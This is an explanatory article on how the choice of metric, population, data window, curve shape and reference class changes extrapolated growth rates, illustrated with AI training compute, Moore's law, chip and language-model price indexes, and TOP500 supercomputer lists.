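# How the choice of metric and reference class changes the extrapolation of technology trends

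## What a trend extrapolation assumes

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has changed, assumes that it will keep changing in the same way, and calculates its value at a later date. The best-known example in technology is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found statistically clear falls in cost for 53 of the 66 technologies it examined, from hard drives to polyester fibre, though most of these costs fell far more slowly than the price of a transistor.

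The calculation takes minutes, but choosing which growth rate to use takes judgement, because one technology can have several. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research organisation updated in November 2026, lists growth of 2.5x per year in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter and 5x per year in the computing used to train the leading language models. Both rates describe the growth of AI computing, but a forecaster who picks the wrong one will be off by a factor of about 30 after five years.

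### From measurements to a growth rate

The forecaster takes the logarithm of each dated value of the quantity, fits a straight line to the logarithms and extends the line. Logarithms help because technologies tend to grow by multiplication. Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* explains that the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. Repeated multiplication therefore becomes repeated addition, and a compound-growth curve becomes a straight line. For example, 10, 100 and 1,000 have the base-10 logarithms 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through the logarithms, called a log-linear trend, means the quantity grows at a constant percentage rate.

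In symbols, if x₀ is the starting value, t the time in years and g the growth factor (the number that multiplies the quantity each year), then

x(t) = x₀ · gᵗ, and so ln x(t) = ln x₀ + b·t, where b = ln g.

The fit supplies the slope b. Two formulas turn it into something readable:

growth factor: g = eᵇ

doubling time: T = ln 2 / b = ln 2 / ln g

Epoch AI gives a growth rate of 4.4x per year for the training compute of notable AI models since 2010. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The doubling time at this rate is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 4.4, which is 0.693 / 1.482 = 0.468 years, or 5.6 months.

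People often misread the slope as the yearly percentage growth. The two are almost the same when growth is slow, so a slope of 0.05 means growth of about 5% a year. According to Duke University, this approximation works for changes of up to about 20%. At 4.4x per year, the slope is 1.48 but the yearly growth is 340%, so reading the slope as "148% a year" understates the growth rate by more than half.

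In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the data centres that had held the record for AI computing capacity since August 2024, measuring capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The record rose from 80,000 to 760,000 over that time. A log-linear fit to ten past observations gave growth of 3.3x per year, a doubling every seven months. Epoch extended the line to April 2028, where it reaches a little over 7 million. To test how much errors in its own estimates could affect the rate, Epoch shifted the capacities and dates at random, within margins it thought realistic, and refitted the line 1,000 times. Nine in ten of the fitted rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x per year. Applied to the May 2026 record, the lower rate gives about 3.6 million H100-equivalents by April 2028 and the higher one about 16 million.

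That spread is typical, because compounding magnifies small differences in the rate:

| Growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x per year | 9.1 months | 98 times |
| 4x per year | 6.0 months | 1,024 times |
| 5x per year | 5.2 months | 3,125 times |

A prominent forecast uses the bottom row. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5x per year and concludes that, if this continues, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030. At 4x per year, the increase would be roughly 1,000 times. Even a discrepancy that looks like rounding can matter. The headline on Epoch AI's page about notable models gives 4.4x per year, while the results table further down gives 4.7x. Over five years, these rates produce increases of about 1,650 times and 2,290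 times, respectively.

### What extending the line takes for granted

Anyone who extends a fitted line assumes that whatever produced the past growth will keep producing it at the same pace. The method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this limitation first. The review also argues that several independent trend lines pointing the same way should raise a forecaster's confidence. That seems right, but independent trends are hard to find. Chip sales, record data centres and training compute all depend on the same investment boom, so growth in all three would slow if the investment stopped.

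Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI checked its data-centre trend against known construction projects and expected no site much larger than Colossus 2, in Memphis, until the second half of 2027. In November 2026 it put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the fitted line's value of about 1.3 million. By the middle of 2027 the line will be near 3 million. If Epoch's expectations are right, that will be about twice the size of the largest site, before new sites bring the record back to trend.

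A less visible assumption concerns the scatter around the line. Ordinary regression treats each deviation as temporary: a bad year leaves no trace on the next. Farmer and Lafond argue for a different model, a random walk with drift, in which each year's logarithm equals last year's plus the average change plus a random shock. Here shocks last. The forecast starts from the latest value, wherever that lies relative to the old line, and its expected error grows with distance. If m is the number of past yearly changes in the data and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, measured against the usual yearly fluctuation, is

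(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and τ²/m comes from estimating the average change with limited data. With 20 past changes, the typical error is about 1.1 times the typical yearly fluctuation one year ahead, 2.6 times at five years and 4.1 times at ten. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what followed. Their random walk was more accurate on average than the regression line, especially at short range.

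### The choices that come before the line

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster makes six choices that shape the result. They choose the metric (the quantity whose growth they want to forecast), the population (the set of items to measure), which part of that population to count, the window (the first and last dates of the data), the shape of the curve, and the reference class (the comparable cases that supply a typical rate or error).

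The choice of metric alone can nearly double the annual growth factor. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6x.

In an analysis that Epoch AI published in 2024, the growth rate of training compute also depended on which models were counted and over what period. Compute for all notable models had grown 4.1x per year since 2010. For notable language models since June 2017, the rate was 9.5x, mostly because they had started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Among models that were in the ten largest when they appeared, growth was 5.3x per year from 2010 but 4.2x after 2018. The 4.2x figure excluded two Go-playing systems with unusually heavy training, and including them reduced it to 3.3x. A database's inclusion rules also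 affect projections. Epoch AI warns that its projected counts of models above a given size cover only notable ones, and that the true number could easily be four times higher for sizes well below the record.

The assumed shape of the curve can reverse a forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this measure and found a doubling every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the 15 leading models in the same data. The curve steepens until its inflection point, on 6 June 2025, and then flattens. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so on this fit the time horizon could never exceed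 twice its June 2025 level, which METR's line passes seven months after the inflection point.

Part of the gap comes from how the two teams weighed the data. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the time horizons themselves, so the newest models dominate the result because their values are by far the largest. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out either curve and call continued exponential growth plausible. Later evidence from another measure counts against an early plateau. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best models were still gaining 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning.

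The reference class matters most when a technology is too young to have much of a record and the forecaster must borrow a rate from other technologies. This is a practical form of the reference class problem in philosophy. Rates differ even among energy technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, whereas coal prices had shown no lasting trend in 150 years.

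### Five machines, three growth rates

The remaining choice is which part of the population to count. Suppose a country has five computers, with speeds of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 units. Two years later it again has five, some of them new, with speeds of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 180. The frontier is the highest speed, the median is the middle speed, and the aggregate is the sum of all five.

| Measure | First year | Two years later | Growth factor | Doubling time |
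|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 20 | 180 | 3x per year | 7.6 months |
| Aggregate | 40 | 250 | 2.5x per year | 9.1 months |
| Median | 5 | 20 | 2x per year | 12 months |

All of these rates are correct. They differ, even though every row uses the same metric, machines and dates, because the largest machine grew faster than the rest. With other numbers the median could grow fastest, as it does when ordinary machines catch up. The average would grow at the same rate as the aggregate, but only because the number of machines stayed at five.

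But the three rates cannot all last. If the trends continue for two more years, the best machine will reach 1,620 units while all five machines together reach about 1,563. That is impossible, so at least one of the rates has to change before then. AI companies face a similar limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and notes that top labs' compute can grow faster than the world total only until their share becomes large. After that, their growth depends much more directly on how fast the industry produces chips.

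### Matching the measure to the question

None of the three rates is the correct one in general, because each answers a different question. Someone who wants to know when any machine will first reach 1,000 units needs the frontier, and at 3x per year the answer is about 19 months after the second count. Someone who wants to know what an ordinary user will have needs the median, and the middle machine takes more than five and a half years to get there. (If most people share the biggest machine, the relevant figure is what the middle user can reach, which may be far above the middle machine.)

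Forecasting when the first model will cross a threshold requires different data from forecasting how many models will have crossed it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The largest training run determines when that threshold is first crossed. To estimate how many models will lie above it, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute for training and then divided it among models of different sizes. They counted about 30 such models in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They also tried a moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for that threshold stays nearly constant, at 14 to 16 models a year.

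A forecaster of electricity demand needs the total across all machines, because the grid has to supply every machine and not only the fastest. The forecast should also measure power rather than computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months (2.3x per year), while computing capacity doubles every seven months. A planner who used the computing trend to forecast the largest site's power needs would overestimate them by a factor of about six after five years, and would still not know the total demand from all the other sites.

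## Choosing what to measure: computer chips and the price of computing

The record for computing capacity doubles faster than the record for power because some aspects of chips improve faster than others. Semiconductor makers have tracked their progress since the early 1960s. In their figures for processors of the same period, growth rates range from about 1% to 60% a year, depending on the metric.

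### What Moore measured

People usually quote Moore's law as a claim about the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965, Moore's *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* tracked something narrower, the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. This number falls somewhere in the middle because a chip with few components spreads the cost of its packaging over too few of them, while a chip with too many is likely to contain a defect. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an entry in its online history of semiconductors, Moore drew a line through five data points covering 1959 to 1964. The number had doubled every year, and he extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975.

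Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its causes. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. Engineers had narrowed the lines on a chip from about 25 micrometres to 5, which fits 25 times as many components into the same area. Larger chips and cleverer layouts accounted for the rest. Moore thought that layouts could improve little further, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. *Moore's Law*, from the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, explains the change in rate differently. It says the early trend described very dense circuits such as memories, while by 1975 Moore had processors in mind. If that is right, the two rates describe different kinds of chip.

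A third version of the law has a doubling every 18 months. Moore denied having said this, insisting in a remark quoted on the technology news site OSNews that he had said one year, and then two. People usually trace the 18-month figure to David House, an Intel executive, who was talking about chip performance, not transistor count. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,024-fold increase, doubling every 18 months gives a 102-fold increase, and doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase.

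Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) argued that the popular versions of the law do not fit the data. People had stretched a claim about the cheapest way to make chips into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Tuomi also found that the doubling time for Intel's processors had varied from one period to another. The criticism is strongest against the 18-month version and against treating the law as exact. It is weaker against the two-year version as a long-run average, because the transistor counts plotted in Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* stay close to doubling every two years for more than half a century.

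### Why clock speed stalled and transistor counts did not

Chip engineers measure progress in cycles. One cycle is the time they need to make the smallest feature on a chip 30% narrower, which halves the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) puts Intel's average cycle at 2.9 years from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. Around 2015, Intel's chief executive acknowledged that the cycle had lengthened to about 2.5 years. This series shows no slowdown in 2004, when clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, stopped rising.

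The cause was heat. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k, which reduces capacitance by the same factor. If they can also lower the voltage by a factor of k, they can raise the clock speed by a factor of k and each transistor will use 1/k² as much power. The same area now holds k² as many transistors, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrink and rise in clock speed leave the power per transistor unchanged, so the heat per square millimetre grows by a factor of k², which means it about doubles with each 30% shrink.

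Adding transistors did not require a faster clock, so transistor counts kept rising. Intel used the extra transistors for additional cores, which are copies of the processor on one chip. The average number of cores rose from 1.0 in 2000–2004 to 3.0 in 2010–2013 among the Intel desktop models for which Byrne and colleagues found performance scores. A second core helps only if the work divides into parts that can run at the same time, so growth in performance on a single thread (one sequence of instructions) slowed much more than growth in performance across all cores.

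John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* contains the standard data series for single-thread performance. To measure performance on work that can use several cores, Byrne and colleagues used scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times processors on standard tasks.

Energy efficiency can also be measured in more than one way. In *Moore's Law Might Be Slowing Down, But Not Energy Efficiency* (2015), Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, separated efficiency at peak output from efficiency in typical use. Peak efficiency is the number of computations per kilowatt-hour at full load. Typical-use efficiency is the computing a machine does in a year divided by the electricity it uses that year, including while idle. Peak efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000, then every 2.7 years. Typical-use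 efficiency kept doubling about every 1.5 years because designers cut the power that idle machines draw. A laptop idles most of the time, so its electricity bill tracks typical-use efficiency more closely, while peak efficiency is the better guide for a server that runs at full load all day.

| Measure | Growth before slowing | Growth afterwards | When it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component density | 44% a year (1994–2014) | about 32% a year | about 2015 |
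| Clock speed | about 40% a year | about 1% a year | 2004 |
| Single-thread performance | 52% a year (1986–2003) | 23%, then 12%, then 3.5% a year | 2003, 2011 and 2015 |
| Performance across cores | 60% a year (1990–2000) | 41%, then 29% a year | 2000 and 2004 |
| Peak energy efficiency | about 55% a year | about 29% a year | 2000 |
| Typical-use energy efficiency | about 60% a year | | had not slowed by 2015 |

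A forecaster in 2004 who assumed that performance would keep growing at its 1990s rate would have expected desktop processors to become 69 times faster by 2013. Performance actually grew by 29% a year, which made them about ten times faster. A forecaster who tracked clock speed would have concluded that progress had almost ended, while one who tracked transistor density would have seen no slowdown.

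### Pricing a fixed amount of performance

Many forecasts depend on the price of computing. The price of a typical processor is a poor measure of it, because this year's processor does more than last year's. Statisticians therefore use two main methods to estimate a quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a fixed amount of performance.

An invented example shows how the two work. In the first year, a company sells a chip with a performance score of 100 for $200 and one with a score of 200 for $400. In the second year, it keeps both prices the same and adds two chips, one with a score of 200 for $200 and one with a score of 400 for $400. Anyone who buys one of the added chips pays half as much for the same performance.

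A matched-model index compares each model's price only with that same model's earlier price. The statistician lists the models on sale in both years, works out how much each price changed and averages the changes. Here both old chips cost what they did before, so the index does not move. The new chips join the comparison in the third year, but only their later price changes count, so the index never includes the halving.

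A hedonic index uses a regression to compare different models. With P for a chip's price, S for its score and D equal to 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, the statistician fits

ln P = a + b·ln S + d·D.

The coefficient b measures how steeply price rises with performance, and d measures how much the price of a given performance changed between the years. Fitting the equation to the first year's chips and the second year's new ones gives b = 1 and d = −0.693. Since e^−0.693 is 0.5, the quality-adjusted price fell by 50%.

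The estimated fall in price depends on which prices the statistician includes. If she also includes the two old chips at their unchanged second-year prices, with equal weight, the estimate shrinks to 19%. That understates the fall if few people still buy the old chips, and few would pay $400 for a score they can now get for $200.

Byrne and colleagues applied the method to Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013, using SPEC scores as the measure of quality. They ran a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years and chained the results together. Their preferred index uses only the prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale, to avoid the problem with old models. They compared it with the official US producer price index for microprocessors, which relies on matched models:

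| Average price change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, performance scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, performance scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Until 2004 the choice of index hardly mattered. After that, the official index nearly stopped falling, while the preferred index kept falling as before. Ten more years of 6% annual declines would reduce the price of a given performance to 54% of its starting level, while ten years of 42% annual declines would reduce it to less than half of one percent.

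The indexes diverged because Intel changed how it set list prices. It cut the price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 60% of models from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of later ones. Byrne and colleagues could not establish why. Intel may have decided to earn more from older chips, or it may have kept list prices fixed while giving large customers unlisted discounts. A check of retail websites found no change in how shop prices related to list prices, but shops serve small buyers, who may never have received the discounts. In either case, a matched-model index built on list prices misses the fall in the price of computing.

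List prices also count against the official figure. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no slowdown towards the end. Because the new chips were better than the old ones, the quality-adjusted price must have fallen faster, though how much faster is less certain. Dividing the price of new chips by their performance would give a fall of roughly 31% a year after 2004. The hedonic figure of 42% is higher because faster chips sold at a steep premium. After 2006, a chip with a 10% higher score cost at least 20% more. This makes the hedonic figure unsuitable for forecasting performance per dollar.

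In the last row of the table, Byrne and colleagues replaced the performance scores with technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and cache size, and their index slowed much as the official one had. Clock speed had been a good stand-in for performance while the two rose together. When clock speed stalled and performance kept rising, the regression treated much better chips as barely improved, so it attributed little of their value to quality.

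Even a well-adjusted price can fall because sellers accept thinner margins. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the 1990s. Margins can shrink only so far, so a forecaster who treats the whole price decline as technical progress and extrapolates it will overestimate future price declines.

Disputes over what to measure matter less over very long periods. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared the performance and cost of hand calculation, mechanical calculators and electronic computers on a common scale. He estimated that performance had improved by between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since people computed by hand, depending on the standard used. The higher figure is 45 times the lower, but over a century and a half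 the difference is only about 2.5% a year. Nordhaus also found that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War, which is a larger problem for extrapolation.

### The price of a language model's answer

Language models present the same difficulty as microprocessors, but they change faster. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a new model often costs about as much per token as the weaker model it replaces. In 2025 Epoch AI therefore measured the price of a fixed level of performance. It chose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and identified each model that reached that score at a lower price than any model released earlier. It then fitted a log-linear trend to those prices.

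Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell between 9x and 900x per year, with a median of 50x. The slowest trend was for models matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The price of a million tokens fell from $2.00 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024, and the trend line is based on six models. The fastest trend was for models matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, and the trend line is based on four models. The 900x figure extrapolates this 63-fold fall to a full year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest trends would last. When it excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose from 50x to 200x per year, so the result depends on the choice of window as well as the choice of benchmark.

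More recent estimates are lower. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13x per year, from 2023. Individual cases can still be far from this average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gave an example from the same research. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 in mid-2026. The cost fell 725-fold in under 18 months, or about 80x per year, compared with the 47-fold fall expected at the average rate.

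Price per token and cost per question can diverge because reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, use many more tokens. Epoch AI therefore left such models out of its 2025 analysis. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included them and measured the cost of whole benchmark runs from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

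Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by 3x to 18x per year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. A company that keeps doing today's task can plan for its bill to fall rapidly, but its bill may rise rapidly if it insists on the best model available. They estimated that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run.

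All of these studies follow the cheapest or best-value models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds price indexes for the models on sale, using a method close to that of Byrne and colleagues. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell less because the improvement arrived with new models while the prices of existing ones barely moved, the same pattern that distorted the microprocessor index. Half of the hedonic fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

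*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a faster decline with a similar technique. Its hedonic index, which gives heavily used models more weight, fell by 71% a year from February 2024 to October 2026. The average price that buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. Posted prices within a market tier fell at an intermediate pace. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

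| What the price buys | Source | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the cheapest model above a fixed score | Epoch AI (2025 analysis) | 50x (range 9x–900x) |
| A given benchmark score, by the cheapest route | Roodman | 13x |
| A benchmark run at a given score, best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | 5x–10x |
| Tokens at fixed capability, weighted by use | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4x |
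| Tokens at fixed capability, unweighted | Zhu | 1.7x |
| Tokens from the same model as before | Zhu | 1.07x |

The difference between the cheapest model and the typical one cannot fully explain the gap between the top and the bottom of this table. When Zhu followed the cheapest listing above a fixed capability in the same data, its price fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. The studies also differ in their dates, in the abilities they test and in whether they count tokens or finished answers. Zhu had too little data on token use to establish any fall in the price of a completed task, and warns that these data cannot be used to test Roodman's result. The size of the decline in 2026 is therefore still uncertain, and a forecaster should use a range of rates instead of only the steepest. All of these rates reflect more than hardware, since AI chips' performance per dollar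 improves much more slowly.

### Criteria for choosing a metric

Other technologies besides chips and language models also have several growth rates. The Computer History Museum's *2015*, a review of fifty years of Moore's law, notes that hard disks gained speed far more slowly than storage density, because a disk has to spin and an arm has to move. Forecasters can also choose the horizontal axis. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) cautions that anyone who extends such trends should consider how time relates to effort, for example to cumulative production. Plots against time and against output look alike while an industry doubles its output every year, but they lead to different forecasts if the industry then stops expanding.

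A forecaster's first priority should be a metric that closely matches the question. Transistor counts are useful to someone who designs chip factories, but a user cares how fast a program runs. In an essay in an OECD book, Kressel objects to economists measuring chip progress by transistor density, because engineers also put much of their effort into other goals, such as energy efficiency. The failure of clock speed as a measure of quality suggests that forecasters who must use a proxy should keep checking that it still moves with the thing it stands for.

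The definition also has to stay the same throughout the record, but "Moore's law" has referred at different times to the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, to transistors per chip and to performance. Where a measure has to change, a period measured both ways makes the change visible. SPEC replaced its tests in 2006, so Byrne and colleagues used the old scores for comparisons up to 2005–2006 and the new ones from 2006–2007, and never compared an old score with a new one.

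A long record of measurements helps forecasters avoid relying on trends drawn from only a few points, like the four-model line on GPQA Diamond, but few technologies have one. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) counted just over 30 technological domains with reliable measurements, which together cover less than 15% of US patents. In software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods.

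A metric is also easier to extrapolate if it has no ceiling within the range of the forecast. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, but the cost of reaching a fixed score can keep falling for a long time. Physical measures have ceilings too, though these are harder to see in advance. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines eleven performance series and finds 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus. Two decades of steady growth therefore don't guarantee that growth will continue for another decade, but the series were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common plateaus are.

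Resistance to gaming matters most when a metric becomes famous. Mollick (2006) describes how chip companies turned predictions from Moore's law into production goals, so that meeting the goals seemed to confirm the law. The transistors were real, but the trend partly reflected the industry's own targets. Developers of language models may similarly train on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. A benchmark can rank models correctly and still give the wrong growth rate. Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one standard correction for measurement error it reduced the estimated price fall from about 53% a year to 30%.

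These criteria often conflict. Transistor counts have a long record and a fairly stable definition, but they are only loosely related to what most users want to know. The cost of a completed task is much closer to that, but its record is only a few years old. Forecasters can extrapolate the older metric and convert the result, for instance from transistors to performance, but they then have to forecast the conversion rate too, because it changes. Before 2004, for example, Intel turned extra transistors into speed much more effectively than it did afterwards.

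## Choosing the best, the typical or the total: supercomputers

After choosing a metric, a forecaster still has to decide which machines to count. Supercomputers have an unusually long record for comparing the options. Every June and November since 1993, the editors of the TOP500 list have ranked 500 of the world's fastest computers. They use a single benchmark, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), which measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second scores one petaflop, and a thousand petaflops make an exaflop.

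For every list, the editors publish the speed of the first machine (the frontier), the speed of the last machine and the total speed of all 500 (the aggregate). The last machine's speed is the minimum a computing centre needs to get onto the list. It is not strictly typical, since the median machine ranks around 250th.

### Three growth rates from one list

The starting values below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2017) and the June 2026 values from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The two lists are 8.58 years apart.

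| | November 2017 | June 2026 | Growth a year | Growth a year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 93 petaflops | 2,198 petaflops | 45% | 42% |
| 100th machine | 1.28 petaflops | 21.85 petaflops | 39% | 38% |
| Last machine | 0.55 petaflops | 2.66 petaflops | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 845 petaflops | 18,740 petaflops | 43% | 42% |

For the first machine, the annual growth factor is (2,198 / 93)^(1/8.58) = 23.6^(1/8.58) = 1.45. The last column uses the November 2026 list, as reported by the Russian trade publication ServerNews in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Ten more years at the June 2026 rates would make the first machine about 40 times faster and the last machine about six times faster.

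For the list's first 15 years, a forecaster could have used any of these series. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) found that the first machine, the last machine and the average all grew 1.91x per year until 2008, doubling every 13 months. The ratio between first and last stayed roughly stable even after 2008. The first machine was about 150 times as fast as the last in 1993 and about 170 times as fast in November 2017. By June 2026 it was more than 800 times as fast.

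### Why the last machine slowed first

After 2008 the last machine's growth fell to 1.55x per year, while the average kept its old pace until 2013. Strohmaier and colleagues, who edit the list, looked for the cause in the machines that were new to each edition. They left out those with accelerators or other unusual processors, then split each machine's performance into the number of processors and the speed of each processor. Growth factors multiply, so the two parts should roughly reproduce the whole:

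before 2008: 1.29 × 1.45 = 1.87

after 2008: 1.07 × 1.45 = 1.55

The first product is close to the measured 1.91, and the second matches the measured 1.55. At least up to 2015, growth slowed because buyers nearly stopped increasing the number of processors in each machine. The processors themselves kept improving at the same rate because chip makers added cores.

The average kept growing at about its old rate for five more years because a few very large machines dominate it. The fastest machine went from 1.1 petaflops in November 2008 to 33.9 petaflops in November 2013, or 1.98x per year, slightly faster than the old trend. Anyone who tracked only the fastest machine or the total in 2013 would have seen no slowdown, although growth at the bottom of the list had been slowing for years.

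In November 2015 the fastest machine still ran at 33.9 petaflops. Extrapolating from there at the old rate of 1.91x per year gives 32 exaflops by June 2026, while using the newer 1.55x rate of the last machine on the list gives 3.5 exaflops. The actual figure was 2.2 exaflops, so the last machine's growth rate gave a much better forecast of the top speed than the top speed's own history did. This one episode doesn't establish that the bottom of a list always changes trend first, but a gap between two series that used to move together is a good reason to find out why.

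*Recent Technology Trends in High-Performance Computing* (Konyukhov and Moskovsky, 2025) describes how people in 2007 and 2008 extrapolated the TOP500 list to predict an exascale machine, one that reaches an exaflop, by 2018. Their arithmetic was sound, because performance growing 1.91x per year from 1.1 petaflops in 2008 would have reached an exaflop in about ten and a half years. The first exascale machine on the list, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, arrived in 2022.

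### How the typical machine fared

To find out how far ordinary supercomputers had fallen behind the leaders, Konyukhov and Moskovsky sorted the machines on each list into classes by their speed relative to the fastest. The top class has more than 25% of the leader's speed, the high class between 5% and 25%, and the base class less than 5%. They then compared the median machine of each class in June 2013 and June 2024.

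| Class | Median, June 2013 | Median, June 2024 | Increase | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 17.2 petaflops | 561 petaflops | 32.7-fold | 37% |
| High | 2.9 petaflops | 98.5 petaflops | 34.0-fold | 38% |
| Base | 0.14 petaflops | 3.4 petaflops | 23.9-fold | 33% |

The ratio of the top median to the base median grew by a factor of 1.4, from 120 at the start to 164 at the end.

The class definitions partly explain this pattern. A machine in the top class has at least a quarter of the leader's speed, so the class median can never fall below that level. A new leader can also move a machine to a lower class even if the machine's own speed stays the same. HPC6, a computer owned by the Italian energy company Eni, runs at 478 petaflops. That was 26% of the leader's speed until June 2026 and has been 22% since, which moves it from the top class to the high class. The top class usually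 has only two to five machines, so its median is the speed of one particular computer. The median rose from 442 petaflops in June 2023 to 561 petaflops six months later, after larger machines had joined the class.

The base figure is more reliable because at least 92% of the list fell into that class throughout the period, so the class median is close to the median of all 500 machines. By this measure, the typical listed supercomputer improved by about a third each year, not much less than the leader's 38% over the same years.

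The top and base classes also grew in different ways. In the top class, the median number of cores rose 9.7-fold and performance per core rose about 3.4-fold. In the base class, the number of cores rose less than fivefold, while performance per core rose about fivefold. The top class pulled ahead mainly because its machines had more cores, and machine size depends on budgets. Konyukhov and Moskovsky attribute the slowdown of the mid-2010s partly to budgets and partly to slower progress in chips. The budget explanation fits Strohmaier and colleagues' findings better.

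Growth in the last machine's performance has slowed further since then. Performance rose from 1.87 petaflops in June 2023 to 2.66 petaflops in June 2026, or only 12% a year. The 20% in the first table is an average over a faster period and a slower one.

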